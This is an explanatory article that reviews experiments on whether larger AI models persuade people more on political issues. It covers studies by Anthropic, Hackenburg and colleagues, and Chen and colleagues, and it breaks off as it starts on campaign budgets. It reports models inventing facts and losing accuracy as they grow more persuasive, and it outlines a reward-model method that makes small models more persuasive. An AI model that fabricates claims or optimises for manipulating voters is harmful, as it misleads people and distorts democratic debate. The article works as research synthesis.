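# Diminishing returns to model scale in AI political persuasion, and what they mean for rival campaigns

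## How is a model's persuasiveness measured, and what did Anthropic find in 2024?

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict and produce language from very large collections of text. They can write political arguments on request, and since late 2022 researchers have run experiments to find out how far such arguments change people's opinions. Some of this research examines whether larger models, which do better at many tasks, are also more persuasive. If they are, an election campaign that can pay for the largest model gains an advantage over a rival that cannot. If size adds little, a cheap model may serve a campaign almost as well, and money spent on a stronger one is largely wasted.

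A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Some models in persuasion experiments have about 70 million parameters, while the largest commercial models of 2024 had more than a trillion, according to unconfirmed reports. Some researchers use "scale" to mean the parameter count, and others use it to mean the amount of computation used in training.

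Size is also only one of the things developers change between models. A model first learns to predict text during training. In post-training, developers then teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse certain requests, and they can train it specifically to persuade. Two models with the same number of parameters may therefore write very different arguments. Researchers call the most capable models at a given time "frontier models".

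Most researchers now measure an argument's persuasiveness by its effect on people's opinions. Participants rate on a numerical scale how far they agree with a policy claim, read an argument for it, and then rate the claim again. The argument is often a static message, meaning a single written text that the reader cannot answer. The persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between people who saw the argument and a comparison group who did not. Some early experimenters instead asked people which of two arguments was more convincing, but Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the field, point out that such judgements are only weakly related to whether an argument changes anyone's opinion.

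### Before-and-after changes and control groups

The simplest score is a person's second answer minus their first. If a group averages 50 on a 0–100 scale before reading an argument and 56 afterwards, the change is 6 points, but some of it may have nothing to do with the argument. People's answers to the same question vary a little from one minute to the next, and encountering an unfamiliar policy may itself make them think. Some people guess what the researcher hopes to see and answer accordingly. Others stay close to their first answer to look consistent, which makes the measured change too small.

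A randomised control group removes most of this uncertainty. The researchers let chance decide who reads the argument and who reads nothing, or something off-topic, so that on average the two groups are alike in every other respect. If the control group drifts from 50 to 52 over the same few minutes, the persuasive effect is 4 points and not 6:

persuasive effect = (after − before in the message group) − (after − before in the control group)

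If the groups are large enough, researchers can skip the first question and compare only the final answers, because random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of such experiments by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), gives an example from work by Goldstein and colleagues on propaganda. Of the people who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with its thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a version written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a difference of about 19 percentage points.

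Researchers still like to ask people's opinions beforehand because it makes the results more precise. Opinions on a policy vary far more between people than a short text will change them, and a starting answer lets the analyst remove much of that variation. To test whether asking twice distorts the result, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared different designs in six studies. They found that repeated questions tended to give the same results with substantially more precision. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a re-examination with 13,163 US adults, found that asking twice consistently shrank the measured effects, but by little enough that the researchers still largely recommend it.

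Measuring persuasion without a randomised comparison is riskier. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) describes a replication of one of the experiments from Clifford and colleagues, about public opinion on foreign aid. Some participants were randomly assigned to see or not see information about the aid budget, then gave their opinion once. Others gave an opinion, saw the information and answered again. The two designs produced substantially different estimates of the information's effect. The randomised design estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average difference between a person's answer with the information and their answer without it. The before-and-after design estimates E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)], the same difference when people have already answered once without the information, which the leading 0 marks. Answering once may change how people respond afterwards, so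 the two quantities may differ.

Several experiments on AI persuasion combine the two approaches. In Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Robb Willer, Jan Voelkel and colleagues asked 4,829 Americans for their support for a policy before and after a short message, while control groups read neutral, unrelated text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers gave their stance on five propositions, on a 0–100 scale, before and after reading a paragraph. One of the five paragraphs was off-topic, so the researchers could measure how much answers change when readers see no argument.

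### Anthropic's experiment

On 9 April 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to connect persuasiveness with scale. The study compared five Claude models. Claude Instant 1.2 and the newer Claude 3 Haiku were compact models, which are faster and cheaper to run. Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus were the frontier models of three successive generations.

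The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, including online content moderation, ethical guidelines for space exploration and the proper use of AI-generated content. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated", for a total of 56 claims. For each claim, three people each wrote a defence of about 250 words, which produced 168 human arguments. The most persuasive author could earn a bonus.

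The models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims, under four different prompts:

- a compelling case that would convince someone sceptical, opposed or on the fence;
- the work of an expert persuader, mixing appeals to emotion, logic and credibility;
- an argument from convincing logical reasoning;
- a compelling argument with freedom to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

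The study had 3,832 participants. They rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings. For example, if one person moved from 3 to 4, another stayed at 4 and the third moved from 5 to 6, the argument would score 0.67. Three readers are too few to measure a single argument's persuasiveness reliably, so the study's main evidence is each model's average score across all its arguments from the four prompts.

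Within each class, every newer generation scored higher than the last. Among the models, Claude 3 Opus scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. The human writers scored higher than Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. A gap of this size could easily have arisen by chance, though the result doesn't show that Opus and the human writers were equally persuasive.

The shifts were modest. Jones and Bergen put the best model's effect at around half a point on the seven-point scale, and Durmus and colleagues report that most participants either didn't move or moved up one point. Half a point is about 8% of the distance from 1 to 7. That percentage gives a rough sense of the effect's size next to experiments that use a 0–100 scale, but the results still aren't comparable because the topics and control conditions also differ.

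The prompt that allowed invented facts scored highest overall. Logical reasoning and evidence, even inaccurate evidence, did better than rhetorical and emotional language, and the researchers suggest that readers may not always check what an argument tells them. The best prompt was not the same for every model, however. This matters for anyone who wants to apply the headline scores to campaigns, because those scores average over good and bad prompts, whereas a campaign could test several and keep the one that worked. (Anthropic's own usage policy at the time prohibited political campaigning and lobbying with Claude, so the company was not offering these models for the purpose.)

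### How far the results reach

The control condition is the weakest part of the design, because no group read neutral text and then rated the same 56 claims again. Durmus and colleagues instead showed people arguments, written by Claude 2, against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and recorded a shift close to zero. This offers some reassurance that participants did not simply agree with whatever they read last.

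But hardly anyone doubts the temperature at which water freezes. Someone who has never thought about ethics in space holds a much looser opinion, which may well change when they are asked again or shift towards what the researcher seems to want. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have reported larger shifts to appear persuadable, and that others may have anchored on their first rating and moved too little. Without a control group rating the same claims, we can't tell which tendency was stronger. The half-point is therefore a before-and-after change that only approximates a persuasive effect.

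The ranking of the models is more reliable than their absolute scores. If readers were randomly assigned to models, any bias from asking them twice should affect readers of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Instant 1.2 about equally, so subtracting one score from the other should cancel it out.

The choice of topics also limits the results. The researchers avoided polarised issues because they expected entrenched opinions to shift less, but most campaigns face entrenched opinions. When the study came out, Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* noted that, in an election year, the study left open how chatbots might affect the most contentious debates. The experiment also covered only single messages in English, on subjects chosen with an American context in mind, and the researchers did not follow up with participants to see whether their new opinions lasted or changed their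 behaviour.

The human writers whom the model matched in 2024 were not experts in persuasion, and newer systems have since become much more persuasive than they were, so the 2024 scores are best read as a record of what an earlier generation of models could do. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes later experiments with that result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that more recent Claude models were the most persuasive of seven frontier models.

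More fundamentally, the experiment did not isolate the effect of model size. A new Claude generation brought changes in training data and post-training along with any change in size, and Anthropic had not published the parameter counts. Any of these differences could have produced the higher scores. Durmus and colleagues nonetheless describe a general trend in which models become more persuasive "as models get larger and more capable", and Noels and colleagues cite the result as evidence that persuasive power grows with scale. Post-training is a serious candidate, since Noels and colleagues also cite later work in which it allowed a smaller model to match or beat a much larger frontier model.

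The trend also rests on only three steps, one between the two compact models and two among the three frontier models. The closest comparison by size is perhaps between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, which belong to the same generation, and the larger model, Opus, scored higher. But without knowing how much larger it was, no one can work out how much each additional parameter added to persuasiveness, or whether each added less than the one before, which would be diminishing returns. That requires models of known size with the same post-training, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) used in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, the preprint of a 2025 article in the journal PNAS.

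## Why did larger models gain so little in the 2025 PNAS study?

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to vary only model size, unlike Anthropic. Most of their models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify the parameters, so the researchers knew each one's size and could give them all the same post-training. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the gains shrank quickly relative to the parameters added. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters performed about as well as the best commercial systems of early 2024.

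### The experiment

The 22 open-weight models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. Models in a family come from the same developer and differ in size, but usually have similar designs and training data. The researchers started with base versions, which had only learned to predict text, and trained each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good answers. The examples covered general tasks and did not teach persuasion. The researchers also tested two commercial frontier models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, as their developers supplied them.

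Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, for a total of 720 messages. The positions included requiring Medicaid recipients to work, abolishing the electoral college and tightening border restrictions. The human benchmark was a set of ten messages, one per issue, that had proved persuasive in an earlier study.

The study ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one issue, and then to an AI message (75% of people), a human message (5%) or a control group that read nothing (20%). Participants gave their opinion only once, at the end, by answering four questions on a 0–100 scale. The control group answered the same questions about the same issues, so the design avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's before-and-after scores.

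Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points (95% confidence interval: 4.07 to 7.48). The average size was 37.9 billion parameters, but the two frontier models raised that average, and 19 of the 24 models were smaller than that. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

### What the logarithmic curve implies

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated how the effect changes with the natural logarithm of the parameter count. Adding one to this logarithm means multiplying the number of parameters by about 2.72, and each such step came with another 1.26 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87). For two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the expected difference is:

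extra persuasive effect = 1.26 × ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds 1.26 × 0.693, or about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds 1.26 × 2.303, or about 2.9. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the interval for a tenfold increase runs from 1.5 to 4.3 points.

These are diminishing returns because the same gain takes ever more parameters. Going from 100 billion to 200 billion parameters adds the same 0.9 points as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, but takes 100 times as many extra parameters. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, though, so every further doubling still adds 0.9 points, however large the model already is.

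On this curve, a tenfold increase in model size raises persuasion by half the average effect of a message, and a model with 300 billion parameters would outperform one with 7 billion by about 4.7 points. The slope alone therefore doesn't support the researchers' statement that frontier models are "barely" more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. That conclusion depends on a different curve and on direct comparisons between individual models.

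### From a "log scaling law" to a curve that levels off

In the 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues called their result a "log scaling law". They had found that adding squared and cubed terms did not improve on a straight line in the logarithm of model size. They left "log scaling law" out of the published title and abstract, probably because they had since compared the logarithmic ("log-linear") curve with four others and found that it was not the best fit.

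The table shows how well each curve fitted. AIC and BIC are scores that fall as the fit gets closer and rise with each extra adjustable term, BIC more steeply, so lower is better. The researchers measured prediction error by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the curve fitted to the others.

| Curve | Levels off at large sizes? | AIC above the best | BIC above the best | Prediction error |
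|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | No | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

Only the saturating-growth curve fits badly. The log-logistic curve has a clearly better AIC than the log-linear curve, but the two are close on BIC and prediction error.

The choice of curve greatly changes the predictions for larger models. If the log-logistic curve is right, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. With a power law, the gain could be as much as 5 points. Extending the original slope of 1.26 gives gains of 2.9 points at 3 trillion and 5.8 at 30 trillion, but these figures aren't exactly comparable with the others because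 the researchers fitted the alternative curves to individual answers, not to the estimated effect of each message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the difference between 1 and 5 points can be highly consequential in politics.

The flattening also depends heavily on the two models the researchers knew least about, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the models' sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each in the main analysis, as a cautious lower bound. When they instead used 1.7 trillion, a figure from unconfirmed reports, the curves that level off fitted the data even better, because the same persuasive effect now came from a much larger model. A wrong guess about size is therefore unlikely to have created the flattening, unless the models were much smaller than 300 billion parameters.

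Differences in post-training are harder to rule out. The researchers trained all the open-weight models identically, but the largest of these had 72 billion parameters. Above that size, any difference in persuasiveness could come from how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models. If the companies had made them less persuasive, the study would underestimate the gains from scale among the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is unlikely, because such training would probably also have made the models worse at creative writing and argument, and both models wrote every political message they were asked for.

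### Did small models really match the frontier?

The difference in persuasive effect between Claude 3 Opus and Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, was not statistically significant. Neither was the difference between Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2-13B. These smaller models cost far less to run, so this may be the study's most practical result for a campaign.

But finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that two things barely differ or that the experiment was too small to detect a real difference. To show that two models are practically equal, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the plausible range for the true difference, usually a 90% confidence interval, lies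 entirely within that limit.

The PNAS experiment had many participants overall but far fewer for each model. A quarter of the people who read AI messages were split among fourteen small models. Judging by the assignment odds, only about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B, compared with about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on a 0–100 scale, the 90% interval for the difference between the two models extends almost 3 points either side of the estimate. The experiment was therefore too small to show that the models were within 1 point of each other. Showing that would take nearly 5,000 readers per model, even if the two performed identically.

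With 22 noisy estimates, a few small models will also by chance look better than they are, and those are the ones that stand out as matching frontier models. The curve is less vulnerable to this selection effect because it draws on all 24 models.

Comparisons across studies also rely on small samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant differences between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, but it had only three to five studies for each group. That is too few to show that newer models are no more persuasive.

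### The argument for a ceiling

To find out why persuasiveness leveled off as models grew, Hackenburg and colleagues examined the messages the models wrote. They measured length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty and the share of moral and emotional words, and none of these significantly predicted how persuasive a model was.

One very basic measure did, a score from 0 to 3 that the researchers call task completion. Each message got one mark for being readable, one for staying on the assigned topic and one for arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers first marked 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the marks. GPT-4 agreed with the human marks 96% of the time, so they used it to score the full set.

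Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated persuasive effect, while the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and both frontier models scored 3. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, in effect comparing models with similar scores, the advantage of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

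This gives a reason to expect a ceiling, whatever the shape of the curve. If larger models are more persuasive because they more reliably produce a readable argument for the assigned side, that advantage runs out once a model does so every time. The frontier models of 2024 already did, so making them larger could not make them more persuasive in this way.

This explanation's weak point is its assumption that task completion makes larger models more persuasive. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, which would have meant committing to it before they collected the data. They also could not randomly assign task completion to models, so the real cause may be something that accompanies it. A model that stays on topic probably also knows more about Medicaid and makes better arguments. With only 24 models, and with size and task completion rising together, a statistical adjustment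 can't cleanly separate these influences.

The score is also coarse. A dull message and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3 if they are readable and relevant and argue for the assigned side. A model with full marks can't improve on this measure, but a larger one might still choose better evidence or anticipate more objections.

The researchers were more cautious about the role of task completion in the published paper than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. In the published abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues call it a "potential mediator", a possible intermediate step between size and persuasion. A summary from Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, goes further and attributes the frontier models' edge simply to writing legible, on-target messages more often. The data are consistent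 with that explanation but can't establish it.

The height of the ceiling is also uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate it at roughly 12 points, averaged across the issues, for models not trained to persuade, and they expect that such training could raise it. A later paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, provides a limited check. It reports that 200-word messages moved British readers by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and by 6.9 when the larger GPT-4.5 did. The two figures come from separate studies, and the first may be too low, since other numbers in the same manuscript imply about 7.2. With either figure for GPT-4o, the larger model's single messages were not much more persuasive, although conversations with the same models had bigger effects.

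### Differences between issues

The gain from model size varied considerably across the ten issues. The average gain per unit of log size was 1.26 points, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.87 points across issues. A tenfold increase in size would therefore add about 0.9 points on an issue one standard deviation below the average and about 4.9 points on an issue one standard deviation above it.

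In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that messages against affirmative action had small effects, and larger models added little. Messages for privatising more of veterans' healthcare had much larger effects, which continued to grow with model size. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Returns to size may diminish faster on some issues, or size may increase the effect by a similar proportion on every issue. For example, if doubling a model's size adds 1 point where messages already work well and half a point where they don't, the relative gain could be the same.

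Individual messages varied even more, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points. That is larger than the 2.9 points expected from a tenfold increase in model size, so a weak message from a large model can easily do worse than a strong one from a small model.

### How this fits with Anthropic's results

Anthropic found that persuasiveness rose with each generation of Claude. This is compatible with the PNAS study, which also found that more capable models tended to be more persuasive, though the gains shrank as models grew. Without parameter counts, we can't tell from Anthropic's scores whether persuasiveness rises steeply or only slightly with model size.

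Post-training may also explain the rising scores, though the PNAS researchers' pilot study offers little evidence that ordinary instruction training is the cause. They trained Llama-2-7B on three sets of instructions and compared the resulting models with Meta's own instruction-trained version. Among 2,325 participants, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness, although that result too does not show that the versions were equally persuasive.

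However, task completion may not explain the difference between the scores of Anthropic's models. Claude Instant 1.2, the least persuasive of the five models, was a commercial product that could presumably write a readable, relevant argument for the side it was given. If so, something else about Claude 3 Opus, whether its size or its training, must have made its arguments more convincing.

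## Does the pattern hold in conversation and with newer models?

The PNAS study tested single written messages from models available by early 2024. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues. Their three experiments had a combined sample of 76,977 UK adults. Larger models were again more persuasive, but differences in post-training could matter more than a tenfold increase in scale.

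Participants rated their agreement with several statements on a 0–100 scale, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, then rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The July 2025 preprint gives the detailed results. The published abstract repeats its main numbers, including gains in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting.

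Conversations were considerably more persuasive than static messages. A chat with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further than a 200-word message from the same model, a gain of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

### How much scale adds in conversation

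Scale here means effective compute, an estimate of the total computation used in a model's initial training. For the open-weight models, this estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with fewer parameters can therefore have greater scale. Llama3-8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B, but Meta trained it on almost four times as much text, so its training used more than twice the compute.

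| Models | Extra points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open-weight models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The open-weight models provide the cleanest test of scale because the researchers trained them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The largest had 405 billion parameters, compared with 72 billion in the PNAS study. Returns to scale still diminish, as they did for static messages.

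The estimated gains from scale don't clearly support Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that scale may help more in conversation than in static messages. In the PNAS study of static messages, persuasion rose by about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters, which is also a tenfold increase in compute if the amount of training text stays the same. The comparison is rough because the PNAS estimate is imprecise and the study included tiny models that could barely write a relevant message.

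Among the models that developers had tuned themselves, persuasiveness showed no reliable trend with scale. The interval is wide enough to include the gain found for the open-weight models, so scale may still help. But other differences between the developer-tuned models clearly mattered. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used roughly five times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 roughly twelve times as much.

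The March version of GPT-4o also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimate a model would gain from 100 times the compute of the frontier models of the time. They attribute the gap to post-training. This assumes that both versions came from the same initial training, which OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm.

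### How a reward model makes a small model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They first tried fine-tuning, in which a model continues its training on new examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A reward model, which predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind, worked much better:

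1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict the change in opinion.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, or 20 in the third experiment.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

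The reward model only selects among the persuading model's drafts and doesn't change its parameters, so the gain depends on how much the drafts differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. A model whose drafts are all alike gains almost nothing, which may be why the method added 2.3 points to the open-weight Llama models but only about 0.6 to models that companies had already tuned extensively.

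The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, though probably less persuasive than the March 2025 version. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones.

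In the experiment, fine-tuning the small model did little by itself. The improvement came from a separate reward model, built on GPT-4o, that judged a dozen drafts of each reply. Anyone copying the method would also need thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. A small reward model might work just as well, but the researchers did not test one.

### More facts, less accuracy

The models also received one of eight prompts at random. The most successful, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some established techniques did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

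The researchers attribute much of this to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

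But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reward model made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of that gain. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps more relevant or better-chosen claims.

Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. An AI model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, 62% were rated accurate under the information prompt and 78% under the others. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August version. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

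The errors may be a by-product of producing many claims quickly, so this doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, by contrast, the Claude models scored highest when they were free to invent facts.

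### Are more capable models more persuasive?

Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. The chatbots discussed two US policies: a $15 federal minimum wage and lower "in-state" college fees for immigrants without legal status. The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, so an effect of 10 means that 10 more people in every 100 did so. These figures aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 opinion scale.

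Claude models ranked highest in both experiments, and Grok 4 generally ranked lowest. In the second experiment, average effects were 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness.

Their experiments don't establish this, because the developers had not disclosed the models' sizes and the researchers did not test whether more capable models were more persuasive. Grok 4 doesn't fit their claim well. They cite its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as evidence of the recent leap in capability, yet it was the least persuasive model overall.

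The averages are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from about 9 to 29, and the interval for Grok 4 from about 6 to 18. Much of the width of these intervals comes from differences between issues and between sides of the argument, which affect all the models, so the ranking is more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest. On the minimum wage alone, Claude led Grok by 6.0 percentage points, about three times the standard error. Its lead over GPT-5 was only 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

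To find out whether newer models did better, one might compare the two experiments, but they differed in more than their models. In August 2025, the chatbots argued for lower college fees and against the higher minimum wage, whatever the participant already thought. In November, they always argued against the participant's existing view. Grok 4 took part both times, and its effect fell from 18.8 to 12.0 on college fees and from 12.7 to 10.7 on the minimum wage. Comparing the other models with Grok 4 removes some of the difference between the experiments:

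| Developer | August model: lead over Grok 4 (fees / wage) | November model: lead over Grok 4 (fees / wage) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.6 / 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 7.3 / 6.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.2 / −1.0 | GPT-5: 3.8 / 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.1 / 1.4 | Gemini 3: 3.2 / 2.9 |

All three developers' newer models had larger leads on both issues. This is some evidence of progress, but the changes are small relative to their standard errors, which are around 2.5 percentage points even on the more precisely measured minimum-wage question. Grok 4 may also have been unusually poor at changing the minds of people who disagreed with it. If the newer models really were better, the cause could be post-training, greater scale or both.

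The ranking also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that the information prompt from the Science study increased the effects of Claude and Grok but reduced GPT's. In November, GPT-5's effect was 20.4 with a plain prompt and 11.0 with the information prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3. The two models were nearly equal when each had its better prompt, so Claude's higher average partly reflects GPT-5's poor result with the information prompt.

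Chen and colleagues also rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion, which doesn't fit easily with the findings on information density. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded, so the suggestion may not have caused the change.

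### AI against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June and later revised, compared AI with skilled people in live text conversations. Its 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

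The researchers then invited the debaters back for about eight hours of coaching. The 43 who returned could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase was not statistically significant, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

AI lost this lead when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to +1.6 points, so any real gap is probably small.

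The limits also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. This supports the idea that AI's advantage comes from supplying more information. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the claims from the effects of longer or faster replies.

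AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 11 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser. In a follow-up in September 2026, the effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and humans, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

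These experiments also give some evidence that newer models are not always more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the "consistently best-performing" of the six models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, puts Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.1 ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, although Opus 4.1 came out before GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.) Claude may have benefited from the information prompt, which the researchers gave to every model in the opinion experiments and which had hurt GPT in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

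The averages show no sign of a large improvement over time either. AI's effect was about 13.9 points in the first two experiments, whose conversations mostly took place around November 2025, and about 12.9 points when the researchers included a third experiment from around April 2026. The figures come from different statistical analyses, so the lower one doesn't show that newer models were worse.

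### A limit on size and a limit on persuasion

A ceiling on gains from size would mean that making a model larger eventually stops helping when nothing else changes. This is a weaker claim than a ceiling on persuasion itself, which no model could exceed however its developers trained or prompted it. The evidence for a ceiling on gains from size comes mainly from static messages, for which the PNAS researchers estimated a limit of about 12 points for models not trained to persuade.

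Conversation and better training can apparently take models past that level without making them larger. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The overall estimate for the average combination was 9.4 points.

Persuasion may still be limited by how much people can take in. In the 2026 experiment, going from 12 claims to 37 came with 4.2 more points, or about 0.17 per claim. That is well below the 0.30 in the Science study, where the average conversation contained fewer than six claims, although the two studies counted claims differently. Hackenburg and colleagues plot persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims. If that relationship continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims,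 far more than most people could absorb in a 14-minute chat.

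## Does a better-resourced campaign gain an edge?

A campaign with more money can buy a stronger model, or it can use an ordinary one to talk to more voters. A simple formula shows how much each is worth when two campaigns, A and B, compete:

net shift = (reach of A × effect of A) − (reach of B × effect of B)

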